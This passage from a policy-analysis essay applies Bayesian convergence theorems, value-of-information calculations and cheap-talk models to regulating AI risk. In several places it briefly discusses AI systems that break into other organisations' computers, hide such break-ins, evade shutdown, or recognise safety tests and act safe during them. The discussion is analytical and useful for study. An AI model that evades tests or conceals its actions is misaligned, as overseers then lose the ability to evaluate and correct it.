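The NRC also requires a risk assessment from anyone seeking certification of a new reactor design, and it may refuse a proposed change that a reactor's owner can't justify. Few AI regulators can demand such analysis, and an agency that can only ask for an estimate has to rely on whatever the developer chooses to calculate.

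## Whether shared evidence will bring the priors together

One response to disputed priors is to wait, in the hope that people who see the same evidence will eventually agree, wherever they started. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people agree on which events are possible and both follow the same growing record, each should expect their forecasts of the future to become almost identical. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and it isn't clear that AI danger meets its conditions.

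### What the theorem guarantees

Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for every way the future could go, and let Pn and Qn be the same probabilities after both people have updated on the first n pieces of evidence. The distance d(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, state the theorem as follows:

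if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d(Pn, Qn) → 0 with Q-probability 1

The second person then assigns probability 1 to the two converging. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, both people do. Both results require evidence that keeps accumulating and eventually settles every event in question.

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over rich languages, testing and randomness*, proved another classic result of this kind for events that a formal language can describe. In 1990, Schervish and Seidenfeld extended the theorem to whole sets of priors. The priors in a set converge together if they all give positive probability to the same events and the set consists of every mixture of a finite number of extreme priors. Priors from 0.38% to 50% on one yes-or-no question meet these conditions if everyone uses the same likelihoods, because every prior in the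 range is a mixture of the two ends.

When people agree on the likelihood ratios, evidence moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so the gap in log-odds never closes. Their probabilities converge only because they all end up close to 0 or all close to 1. Before that, evidence can create disagreement about what to do. At k = 10, where the break-even probability is 9.1%, people with priors of 0.38% and 3% both let an untested system proceed. After a result with a likelihood ratio of 5, their probabilities are 1.9% and 13%, so one proceeds and the other restricts. If the result instead has a ratio of 1,000, their probabilities are 79% and 97%, and both restrict.

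### Agreement on what is possible

Two people can satisfy absolute continuity while giving an event probabilities of 1% and 99%, but they violate it if one gives the event zero and the other gives it one in a million, as Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. The gap between superforecasters and AI experts is therefore not an obstacle to convergence, but the few forecasts of exactly zero in the 2022 tournament are.

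Nielsen and Stewart also calculate what happens when the condition holds only partly. They split the first person's probabilities into a share δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to the second person's, and a remainder on outcomes to which the second person gives probability zero. The first person must then expect the two to converge with probability δ and to end up as far apart as possible with probability 1 − δ. Suppose one forecaster gives danger a probability of 3%, another gives it zero, and unlimited evidence would reveal the truth. The first should expect agreement with probability 97% and permanent, total disagreement with probability 3%. They would disagree if AI is dangerous, which is when agreement would matter most.

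The condition can also fail when nobody has ruled out danger. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 5% of audits will find a break-in by an AI system, and another is certain that the figure is 8%. Each considers any finite series of audit results possible. But over an unlimited series, each gives zero probability to the long-run rate the other expects, so their forecasts never converge. They would converge if each gave the other's figure even a tiny probability.

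*Merging and testing opinions*, like Nielsen and Stewart's paper, treats absolute continuity as essentially necessary for this kind of agreement. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that a weaker kind, in which two people's predictions of the near future come together, is possible in many cases without absolute continuity. Forecasters might therefore come to agree about next year's AI incidents while still disagreeing about the end of the century.

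### A common stream of evidence

Much of the evidence about AI danger isn't public. Developers hold the records of their own tests, and Anthropic found three of its break-ins only by searching old evaluation runs. People may also disagree about what happened in an incident, such as whether an agent knew that its target was real. Stewart and Nielsen prove that opinions can still converge when the evidence is uncertain, but one of their conditions is that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the evidence itself.

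The requirement that evidence eventually settles the question is harder to meet. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes someone who watches endless tosses of a coin to learn both its bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the bias but not the denomination. An AI system that can recognise tests presents the same difficulty, because it could behave the same way in them whether or not it is dangerous. Human extinction would settle the question, but no one would be alive to update on it.

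### Different readings of the same evidence

People can disagree more after seeing the same evidence if they assign it different likelihoods. Suppose Fay gives AI danger a probability of 10% and Gus gives it 3%. A company then discloses that one of its models broke into another organisation's computers. Fay thinks this disclosure is twice as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is not. Gus thinks it is half as probable, because he expects dangerous systems to hide their break-ins and takes the disclosure as a sign that the company's controls work.

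| Disclosures so far | Fay's probability of danger | Gus's probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 18% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 64% | 0.2% |

The table assumes that they treat each disclosure as separate evidence of the same strength. At k = 5, where the break-even probability is 17%, both would proceed before the first disclosure, but Fay would restrict after it. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly. Nielsen and Stewart show that two people move apart in this way exactly when the one with the lower probability has a likelihood ratio below 1 and the other's is above 1.

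They also describe two people who agree on a probability, then disagree after seeing one toss of a fair coin. The first gives some claim a 10% chance of being true and the second gives it 90%. Before the toss, both give a 50% probability that the coin and the claim will "match", meaning that the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or it lands tails and the claim is false. If the coin lands heads, a match requires the claim to be true, so their probabilities become 10% and 90%. If it lands tails, they become 90% and 10%.

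Evidence can also bring people's estimates closer together when they assign it different likelihoods. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration interpreted deadly AI incidents so differently that such incidents would have narrowed the gap between their estimates.

A more troubling result is that people may never agree even if they are almost sure how to read the evidence. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that if nobody ever observes the underlying state directly, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem can secure agreement on future signals without agreement on the state that produces them. They prove that, for any standard model in which people eventually agree, some vanishingly small uncertainty about how to interpret the signals is enough to leave lasting disagreement about the state.

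Suppose Hana and Ivo both start with a 3% probability that AI is dangerous, and both expect regular audits of AI systems to find unauthorised actions at a steady rate. Hana expects a rate of 30% if AI is dangerous and 10% if it is safe. Ivo expects 40% if it is dangerous and 20% if it is safe. Each is 99% sure that their expected rates are right to within one percentage point, and thinks that otherwise the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. After thousands of audits, the rate turns out to be 30%.

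When the audits find something 30% of the time, Hana becomes more than 99% sure that AI is dangerous, because she considers that rate about 5,000 times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Ivo expected no rate near 30% in either case, so he concludes that he misunderstood the audits and still puts the probability of danger at 3%. They now agree that the next audit has a 30% chance of finding something, and further audits won't change either view. Each could have predicted that the audits would change at most one of their views, because Ivo would learn nothing about the danger from any rate Hana expects, and Hana would learn nothing about it from any rate Ivo expects.

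More bad results may not increase someone's concern, because they can also cast doubt on the test. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty instruments or unusual geology. Similarly, a sceptic who learns that all eight models in ScopeBench broke their limits might decide that the test measures something other than danger.

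Two of their findings limit the result. In their main example, people still come to agree despite small uncertainty if the probability of a departure from the expected rate falls fast enough with its size, as it does under a normal distribution. And when the uncertainty is small, people's beliefs can be very close for a long time before they separate. That period could be long enough for a regulator, but only if people start out interpreting the evidence in nearly the same way, and the adversarial collaboration gives little reason to expect that.

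### Whose certainty it is

The words "with probability 1" refer to the forecasters' own probabilities. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on its Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs. Two forecasters can therefore each be certain that they will agree and still be wrong. The philosopher John Earman, whom Nielsen and Stewart quote, complained that "almost surely" sometimes serves as "a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept".

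Belot turns this into an objection to Bayesianism. He targets a related family of theorems, under which a Bayesian must be certain of converging to the truth. He considers someone who sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it encodes a rational number. Every Bayesian would fail to converge to the truth on infinitely many strings, and for Bayesians who are open-minded in a certain sense, failure is the typical outcome. Yet they must give failure a probability of zero, and Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance.

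Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability of at least one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Without this rule, a Bayesian may doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. The reply clears Bayesians of the charge of arrogance by giving up the guarantee of convergence, so it doesn't help anyone who was relying on that guarantee.

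Nielsen and Stewart's objection matters more for AI policy. They argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity, and that when there are enough possibilities, no prior can give all of them a positive probability. They also argue that it takes evidence to show that members of a scientific community share enough assumptions to satisfy the condition, and that defining a scientific community as one that satisfies it would assume what has to be shown. The people who disagree about AI risk also come from several communities.

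### How little survival reveals

Suppose all the conditions hold and the only evidence is that humanity is still here. A 0.38% forecast of extinction by 2100 implies a 99.62% chance of survival, and a 3% forecast implies a 97% chance. Reaching 2100 would favour the lower forecast by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. An observer who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would raise their confidence in the lower one from 50% to 50.7%.

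If the risk is spread evenly over time and the rates stay the same, it would take about 6,700 years of survival to favour the lower forecast by a factor of 10. Higher forecasts and nearer deadlines are easier to test.

| Forecast of extinction | Deadline | Factor by which survival favours the superforecasters' 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2100 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 2100 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2100 | 2.0 |
| 10% (the lower limit of Evan Hubinger's estimate) | Ten years | 1.11 |
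| 70% (Marcus Williams, if nobody regulates or slows down) | Three years | 3.3 |

If governments or companies do act, Williams's forecast remains untested.

Predictions about intermediate events can show much sooner which forecasters are more accurate. When AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the result favoured the tournament's AI experts over its superforecasters by a factor of 3.7. Measured in bits, that is about 50 times as much evidence as survival to 2100 would provide. However, it is evidence about who understands AI progress, and only indirectly about who is right on extinction.

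An informative prediction has to meet three requirements:

- The forecasters must give it clearly different probabilities. If two people give 40% and 20% to each of a series of independent events, it takes about 30 events to favour one of them by a factor of 20. If they give 60% and 20%, it takes eight or nine.
- It must resolve before the decision it is meant to inform.
- The disagreement about it must come from the same assumptions as the disagreement about danger. Otherwise the result shows who forecasts better without showing who is right about the danger.

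Many popular questions fail the first requirement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8 of its panel, run from 20 April to 11 May. One question, based on a measure from METR, asked for the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI will be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Both groups also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Because the two groups' forecasts are so close, the results on either question will hardly help to choose between them.

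The adversarial collaboration asked a more informative question, which was whether evaluators will find that AI can replicate itself and evade shutdown. Going by the groups' median forecasts, a positive finding would favour the concerned group by a factor of 25, and a negative finding would favour the sceptics by a factor of 1.3. Measured in bits, the negative finding would provide about ten times as much evidence as survival to 2100 would for distinguishing between the tournament's two medians.

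### What people did with new evidence

In March 2026 an audience at Harvard answered the same questions before and after hearing arguments about AI extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended.

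After an hour of argument, the audience's mean probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Going by the means, the audience treated the argument as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Before the event, people's estimates did not vary significantly with how much they already knew about the subject. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher figures. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the mean rose by 12 points. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates, two lowered them, and the mean fell by 4 points. Ten people are too few to establish that experts react differently, but the overall pattern is what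 the theory predicts when people interpret the same arguments differently.

The survey is a weak guide to how the public would react. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their mean estimate before it began was three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question that did not assume unimpeded development. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. The audience moved towards his view and further from the researchers'.

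Over a longer period of nine months, 264 experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel answered the same question twice, in summer 2025 and again in Wave 8. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups halved. The public's mean rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so its gap with the experts widened. About three-quarters of the 264 stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

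The two groups, whose extinction forecasts differ eightfold, do converge on this scale. But the scale measures how important AI will be, not how dangerous. People can agree that AI will matter as much as electricity and still disagree about whether it will kill people.

Wave 8 closed on 11 May 2026 and Wave 9 on 10 June, before companies began disclosing in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. These waves can therefore provide only a baseline, and measuring the effect of the incidents requires asking the same people the same questions again. Statements by individuals are a poor substitute. Chivers reported in September that Paul Christiano "now" sees a meaningful risk of losing control of AI, which suggests that his view has changed. But without before-and-after figures, nobody can calculate by how much, or compare the change with a sceptic's.

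### Before the decisions fall due

Developers decide whether to release a system within weeks or months, and regulators may soon have to do the same. The priors are very unlikely to converge in that time. Survival so far is almost useless as evidence, more informative predictions take years to resolve, and people who read the evidence differently may move further apart. In practice, a policy that depends on experts agreeing allows releases to continue until they do.

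People are more likely to agree on a particular decision than on the probability of danger. At k = 100, everyone with a prior from 0.38% to 50% would restrict a system after a result with a likelihood ratio above 2.6, even though their probabilities of danger would still range from 1% to over 70%. This requires them to agree on the likelihood ratio, which is more likely if they commit to it before anyone knows the result. Fay and Gus could each have written down in advance how probable a disclosed break-in would be if AI were dangerous and if it were safe. If they had still disagreed, a regulator would have known before the first incident that disclosures would not settle the matter.

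## Whether to learn more about the prior or about the system

Waiting for priors to converge takes too long for most decisions, but a decision-maker can still do research before choosing. They can study the prior, for example by counting how many comparable systems turned out to be dangerous, or test the system at hand. To compare the two kinds of research, they can calculate the expected value of information for each, which is the expected loss from the best action now minus the expected loss from the best action after learning the result.

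*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes three measures of the value of information. Schlaifer (1959) used the expected gain in money, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) used the expected gain in utility, and Howard used the most a person should pay for the information. For someone who simply minimises expected cost, as in the two-action model, all three are equal.

*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints a 1966 paper in which Howard explains why a measure of information based on probability alone isn't enough. By the standard measure from communication theory, losing all your assets on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable. The bits used earlier have the same limitation, since they measure how far evidence moves the odds but not what that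 change is worth.

In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. The second range is only twice as wide, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs, because the company can use it to decide whether it wins. Similarly, a wide range of priors does not show that research on the prior is valuable.

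### What each answer is worth for one system

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed danger has a loss of k = 100, and the decision-maker gives equal weight to priors of 0.38% and 10%, which average 5.2%. The expected loss is then 0.95 from restricting an untested system and 5.2 from proceeding, so the decision-maker restricts.

If research established that the right prior was 0.38%, the decision-maker would proceed instead, with an expected loss of 0.38. If it established 10%, they would still restrict, with an expected loss of 0.90. The average is 0.64, so learning the prior would reduce the expected loss by about 0.31. Learning whether this particular system is dangerous would prevent every error and eliminate the whole 0.95.

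For a single decision, perfect knowledge of the system is always worth at least as much as perfect knowledge of the prior, because someone who knows the system no longer needs the prior. Someone who knows only the prior can still be unlucky, and the 0.64 is the loss from that bad luck. *The value of information*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the general rule: perfect information is worth the expected loss of the best action available without it, so no study can be worth more. Howard compares this limit to the Carnot engine, the ideal against which engineers judge real engines.

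| Cost ratio k | Best action now | Expected cost now | Saved by learning the prior | Saved by learning the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Proceed | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 10 | Proceed | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 20 | Restrict | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 100 | Restrict | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | Restrict | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

Information has no value for a decision if it cannot change the action. At k = 5 and k = 1,000, the case lies in a prior-insensitive region, where both priors lead to the same action, so research on the prior has no value for that decision. Testing the system could still be very valuable in those cases. Research on the prior is most valuable when the mean prior is close to the break-even probability, as it is at k = 20.

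### When many systems share a prior

A finding about one system usually helps with one decision, while a finding about the prior can help with every similar system. Let a study of the prior cost C once, let a perfect study of each system cost c, and suppose that n systems are coming. Studying every system costs n × c and leaves no errors. Studying only the prior costs C and leaves an expected cost of 0.64 per system. At k = 100, the study of the prior is therefore the better choice when

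C/n < c − 0.64

Studying the prior must also be better than doing no research, which requires C/n to be below 0.31. If a system study costs 0.8 and the study of the prior costs 3, studying the prior is the best option once there are at least 19 systems. If a system study costs less than 0.64, studying the prior alone is never the best option. These costs include any delay that the research causes, which may well cost more than the researchers do.

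The decision-maker can also learn the prior first, then study individual systems only if it turns out to be 10%. At a prior of 0.38%, the expected loss from proceeding untested is only 0.38, so a system study that costs more than that isn't worth doing. The next table shows how much learning the prior then saves.

| Cost of studying one system | Best policy if the prior stays unknown | Saved per system by learning the prior | Systems needed to repay a study costing 3 |
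|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Study every system | 0 | Never repaid |
| 0.5 | Study every system | 0.06 | 50 |
| 0.8 | Study every system | 0.21 | 15 |
| Above 0.95 | Restrict every system | 0.31 | 10 |

Studying systems also provides a base rate, which weakens the case for a separate study of the prior. If the first 27 systems all proved safe, the decision-maker would have learned enough to let the next one proceed untested. The case is also weaker if the danger comes from a single flaw that either every system has or none has. A thorough study of one system then settles the matter for all of them, so reusable results are no longer an advantage of studying the prior.

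### Tests and studies that can be wrong

The value of perfect information is only an upper limit on what an experiment's information is worth. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies deciding which AI projects to fund, therefore calls for estimating the value of the specific experiment. A pilot that costs more than its information is worth should not go ahead unless it has some other justification. In one of the framework's examples, the information's value is exactly zero. A "shadow run" records an AI system's errors but not the benefit of using it, so it provides no information about the benefit. Similarly, a safety test that measures what a system can do may reveal little about what it tends to do.

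The next table compares tests that flag 10% of safe systems, using the same two priors and k = 100. It assumes that running the tests takes no resources.

| Share of dangerous systems flagged | Saved by the test alone | Saved by learning the prior alone | Saved by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The first test is worthless on its own because the decision-maker would restrict even after a pass. It becomes useful once they know the prior is 0.38%, since a flag would then change their mind about proceeding. Running the test and learning the prior are therefore worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Howard found the same in the bidding problem, where knowing both unknowns was worth 29/96 and the separate values added up to 28/96. With the strongest test, learning the prior adds nothing, because the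 decision-maker follows the result whichever prior is right.

The test has no value if it flags fewer than about 84% of dangerous systems. A test that normally flags 90% would fall below 84% if about 8% of dangerous systems recognised it and behaved like safe ones. Kovařík and colleagues model testing as a game in which the evaluator wants the AI to be unable to tell a test from real use. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, because the AI is in the same position as a deployed AI that can't remember whether it has already been tested. When a test's detection rate is near 84%, making the test harder to recognise is worth more than repeating it.

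Research on the prior must meet an even stricter condition. Suppose a study points to one of the two priors and is equally reliable whichever one is correct. At k = 100, it must be right about 94% of the time before it can change the decision, and a study that is right 95% of the time saves only 0.07. Existing methods are probably far less reliable than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that eight weeks of collaboration barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

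Designing a study that could settle which prior is right is much harder than funding one. If a false alarm costs $100 per American, as in the earlier example of a six-month delay, it costs about $34 billion in total, and knowing the right prior would be worth about $10 billion for a single release. A $10 million study would then pay for itself on average if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the question.

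### Bates's argument for studying the prior

Bates wants funders to spend far more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. Bates uses a model by Joseph Carlsmith in which an out-of-control AI causes catastrophe only if six things happen in turn. For example, aligned systems must be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and a misaligned system must gain enough power to disempower humanity. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step. Multiplying their typical answers gives an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

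Bates then picked a random respondent's answer for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and at least 50% in about 5% of them. Low results are common because one low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers to the other steps can't make up for it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged.

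The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across the runs, while the arithmetic mean is 9.65%. The earlier expected-cost argument implies that only the arithmetic mean matters for a single immediate decision. For an untested system, the two figures lead to opposite actions when k is between about 9 and 62.

Readers who replied to Bates found two further reasons to reject 1.6% as the overall probability. First, on the forum version's figures, there is a 7.6% chance that the risk exceeds 35%, which alone adds at least 2.7% to the overall probability. Second, when the steps are drawn independently, the average of their products equals the product of their averages. At a reader's request, Bates calculated the product of the averages from the survey and got 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's mean. Uncertainty about the inputs therefore did not lower the probability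 that matters for acting now.

Bates has a stronger argument about learning, where the spread does matter. One reader described three situations in which the overall chance of danger is 10%. At k = 20, a decision-maker who must act at once restricts in all three, with an expected loss of 0.90. But the value of learning more before acting differs greatly among them.

| Possible levels of risk | Mean | Saved by learning which level is right |
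|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 10% | 0 |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 10% | 0.40 |
| 0.1% (nine chances in ten) or 99.1% (one in ten) | 10% | 0.88 |

In the last row, learning the prior is almost as good as learning about the system, because each possible prior puts the probability of danger close to 0 or 1.

Bates's own example is a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. A builder mentions that an electrician called Smith did bad work, so the risk is 50% if Smith wired the house and 1% otherwise. The owner should leave the house alone if it is safe and sell or rewire it if it is dangerous, so the first step is to find out who wired it.

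Research may not be able to settle the disagreement about AI risk, because a spread of opinions in a survey doesn't show that there are facts somebody could discover. One reader imagined two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. The first thinks a chance event in 2040, like a coin toss, will decide the outcome. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Both would answer 50% in Bates's survey, but at k = 10, research on how hard alignment is would reduce the second person's expected loss by 0.45 and the first person's by nothing.

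The share of low-risk worlds also depends on the method. Bates concedes that the simulation is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are correlated, since it draws each one independently. Removing extreme answers raised the 1.6% to about 7%. Critics add that a model with six necessary steps favors low results, while one with many separate routes to catastrophe would favor high ones.

Bates estimates that finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world could be worth trillions of dollars, the amount it would save on protective infrastructure that a low-risk world would not need. This estimate assumes that the answer is perfect and that society would otherwise build the infrastructure. Bates's simulations are more useful for deciding what to study. In them, one of the best predictors of whether a world was safe was the chance of containing a power-seeking AI, which researchers can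 at least partly study by testing systems.

### The cost of waiting

While research goes on, the system is either in use or held back. In the earlier example with two priors and k = 100, the test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. Holding back a safe system during the test causes part of the loss that a false alarm would. If the developer holds the system back, the test is worthwhile only if the loss from waiting is no more than 39% of the loss from a full restriction. If a full restriction means a six-month delay, the test must finish within about ten weeks.

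Keeping the system in use avoids that delay but exposes people to harm. Suppose the test takes a tenth of the restriction period, and a dangerous system would do a tenth of its total harm in that time. At k = 100, keeping it in use has an expected loss of 0.52, compared with 0.09 for holding it back. At k = 10, the expected loss from keeping it in use is only 0.05, so that is the better choice. In this case, the break-even probability for the final decision also determines whether to keep the system in use during the test.

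That is true only if the developer can still withdraw the system. Once a developer has published a model's weights, learning that the model is dangerous prevents almost none of the harm. At k = 10, someone with these two priors would publish if they had to act at once. If a perfect test were available first, they should wait for it as long as the loss from waiting was less than about 55% of the loss from a full restriction. So the chance to learn can justify a delay even when the mean prior favors proceeding.

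How much society should give up for such delays depends on how it values growth against survival. In one version of their model, Growiec and Prettner let the extinction risk grow over time but cap it so low that it looks almost negligible. Their social planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to remove it, especially if the planner discounts the future only slightly and AI brings fast growth. As before, that result depends on the very high value Growiec and Prettner place on being alive.

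Learning early isn't always best, because knowledge goes out of date. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety knowledge loses value as AI becomes more capable. Knowledge gained early reduces risk over more of the development that follows, but it has lost more of its value by the time a given later model arrives. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive, which is another reason to pause later. In the paper's worked scenario, the best time to pause is at a milestone called the Automated Coder, where a pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

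Findings about the prior also become less useful as new systems are released. If a finding is a fifth less useful for each system than for the one before, the savings at k = 100 start at 0.31 and total at most about 1.5. A study that costs 3 would therefore cost more than it saved, however many systems followed.

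## Whether people overstate their priors to move the threshold

Research on the prior is useful only if forecasters report what they believe. When a threshold depends on stated priors, people have an incentive to overstate the danger if they want a system restricted and to understate it if they want it released. The incentive need not be financial. Someone who sincerely puts the danger at 10% but thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm may be tempted to say 50% to a regulator who treats a miss as only 5 times as bad.

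### Why only rough information gets through

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it can't be verified and making it doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In the model, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in, and the advice can be more informative when the two have closer interests.

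Wolitzky's lecture notes (2024, *Lecture 4*) give the standard example. In an AI version, a forecaster knows the probability of danger, while the regulator considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. The regulator wants to set a level of caution equal to the true probability, and the forecaster wants a level b points higher. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the level set and the level they want.

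Complete honesty can't last. If the regulator believed every number, a forecaster with b = 10 who thought the risk was 20% would say 30%. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, and the forecaster would then say 40%. Communication is stable only if a forecaster on the boundary between two intervals is indifferent between them, which requires:

next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4b

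Here b is how far above their own figure the forecaster wants the regulator's figure to be. With b = 10 points, reports can distinguish at most two intervals, below and above 30%. The regulator chooses 15% after a low report and 65% after a high one. A forecaster at 30% wants 40%, which is equally far from both, so either report suits them. A report of 90% therefore reveals only that the forecaster's figure is above 30%. With b = 2 points, five intervals are possible, divided at 4%, 16%, 36% and 64%. With b at 25 points or more, the regulator learns nothing from the report.

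When the only choice is to restrict or proceed, the forecaster can convey even less. Suppose the regulator has k = 10 and thinks the forecaster's true estimate is equally likely to be 0.38%, 3%, 10% or 50%. The forecaster has k = 100, so they want restriction at every figure except 0.38%, and their advice will in effect be either "restrict" or "proceed". If they say "restrict", the average of the three remaining estimates is 21%, above the regulator's break-even probability of 9.1%, so the regulator restricts. It would prefer to proceed at 3%, but it can't tell 3% from 50%. If the forecaster had k = 1,000, they would say "restrict" at all four figures, and the regulator would learn nothing from the advice.

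Committees have a similar problem. Celik and Severinov study members who have similar preferences but weigh mistakes differently. Even when members communicate as well as their incentives allow, the committee may make decisions that go against its members' preferences.

People have less reason to lie about some questions than others. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who only wants a sale can still credibly tell a buyer which of two goods is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a campaigner who wants every AI system restricted may have no reason to lie about which of two systems is more dangerous. Wolitzky also describes a way to get the truth from several people, by taking an action they all dislike whenever they disagree. This works only if they all know the truth, because then any disagreement means someone is lying. It would not work on AI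 forecasters, who disagree even when they are honest.

### Mean, median and range

A regulator that collects many reports can limit what each person gains by misreporting. Suppose 20 people report priors of 0.38%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50%. One of the people who reported 10% then changes their answer.

| Method | Original reports | One person moves from 10% to 90% | The same person moves from 10% to one in a million |
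|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.5% | 17.5% | 13.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.8% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Midpoint of the range | 25.2% | 45.2% | 25.0% |

The mean moves by 4 points and the median doesn't move. The midpoint, which minimax regret uses for an untested system, moves by 20 points because one person has set the upper end of the range.

Reporting a low probability barely moves the mean or the midpoint, so an opponent of restriction would do better to argue that the highest estimates aren't credible. A low report has a larger effect than a high one only when estimates are combined using the geometric mean of odds.

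People who expect others to exaggerate have a reason to exaggerate too. Suppose a regulator averages two people's reported probabilities of danger. Dora wants the result to be 30% and Emil wants 10%. If Dora reports 30%, Emil reports 0%, bringing the average to 15%. Dora then reports 60% and gets her 30%, because Emil can't go below zero. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, show that only limits on the permitted reports can stop this escalation, and that every participant, with at most one exception, will sometimes be stuck at a limit. Probabilities have limits at 0% and 100%, but log-odds have none, so a regulator that averages log-odds would have to set its own.

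Financial regulators have seen banks misreport estimates to move a benchmark. LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, was a trimmed mean of banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs, and Rausser and colleagues note that manipulation charges against banks led to huge settlements. NYU Stern's *New Research Proposes a New Method to Set LIBOR Rates* describes research finding that using the median could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation. *Are interest rate fixings fixed?* considers manipulation by up to three banks at once and finds that a larger panel also helps.

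### What the median guarantees

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin studied methods of combining people's reports when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favorite result and never prefers one that is further away in the same direction. He proved that a method that treats everyone equally gives no one a reason to misreport if and only if it takes the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers chosen in advance. *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) restates this result and extends it to experts' probabilities.

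Using the median discourages misreporting because someone whose preferred figure is above the median can change it only by reporting a figure below it, which moves the result further from what they want. With 20 reports, the usual median averages the tenth and eleventh figures in order, which leaves a small incentive to misreport. Using the eleventh alone removes that incentive.

The fixed numbers let a regulator be more cautious without encouraging people to lie. Adding six zeros and fifteen 100%s to the 20 reports makes the median of all 41 numbers equal to the fifteenth-lowest report. Always using the highest report would also satisfy the theorem, but it would let the most alarmed person decide. A rule that doesn't encourage lying therefore doesn't necessarily limit the influence of extreme opinions.

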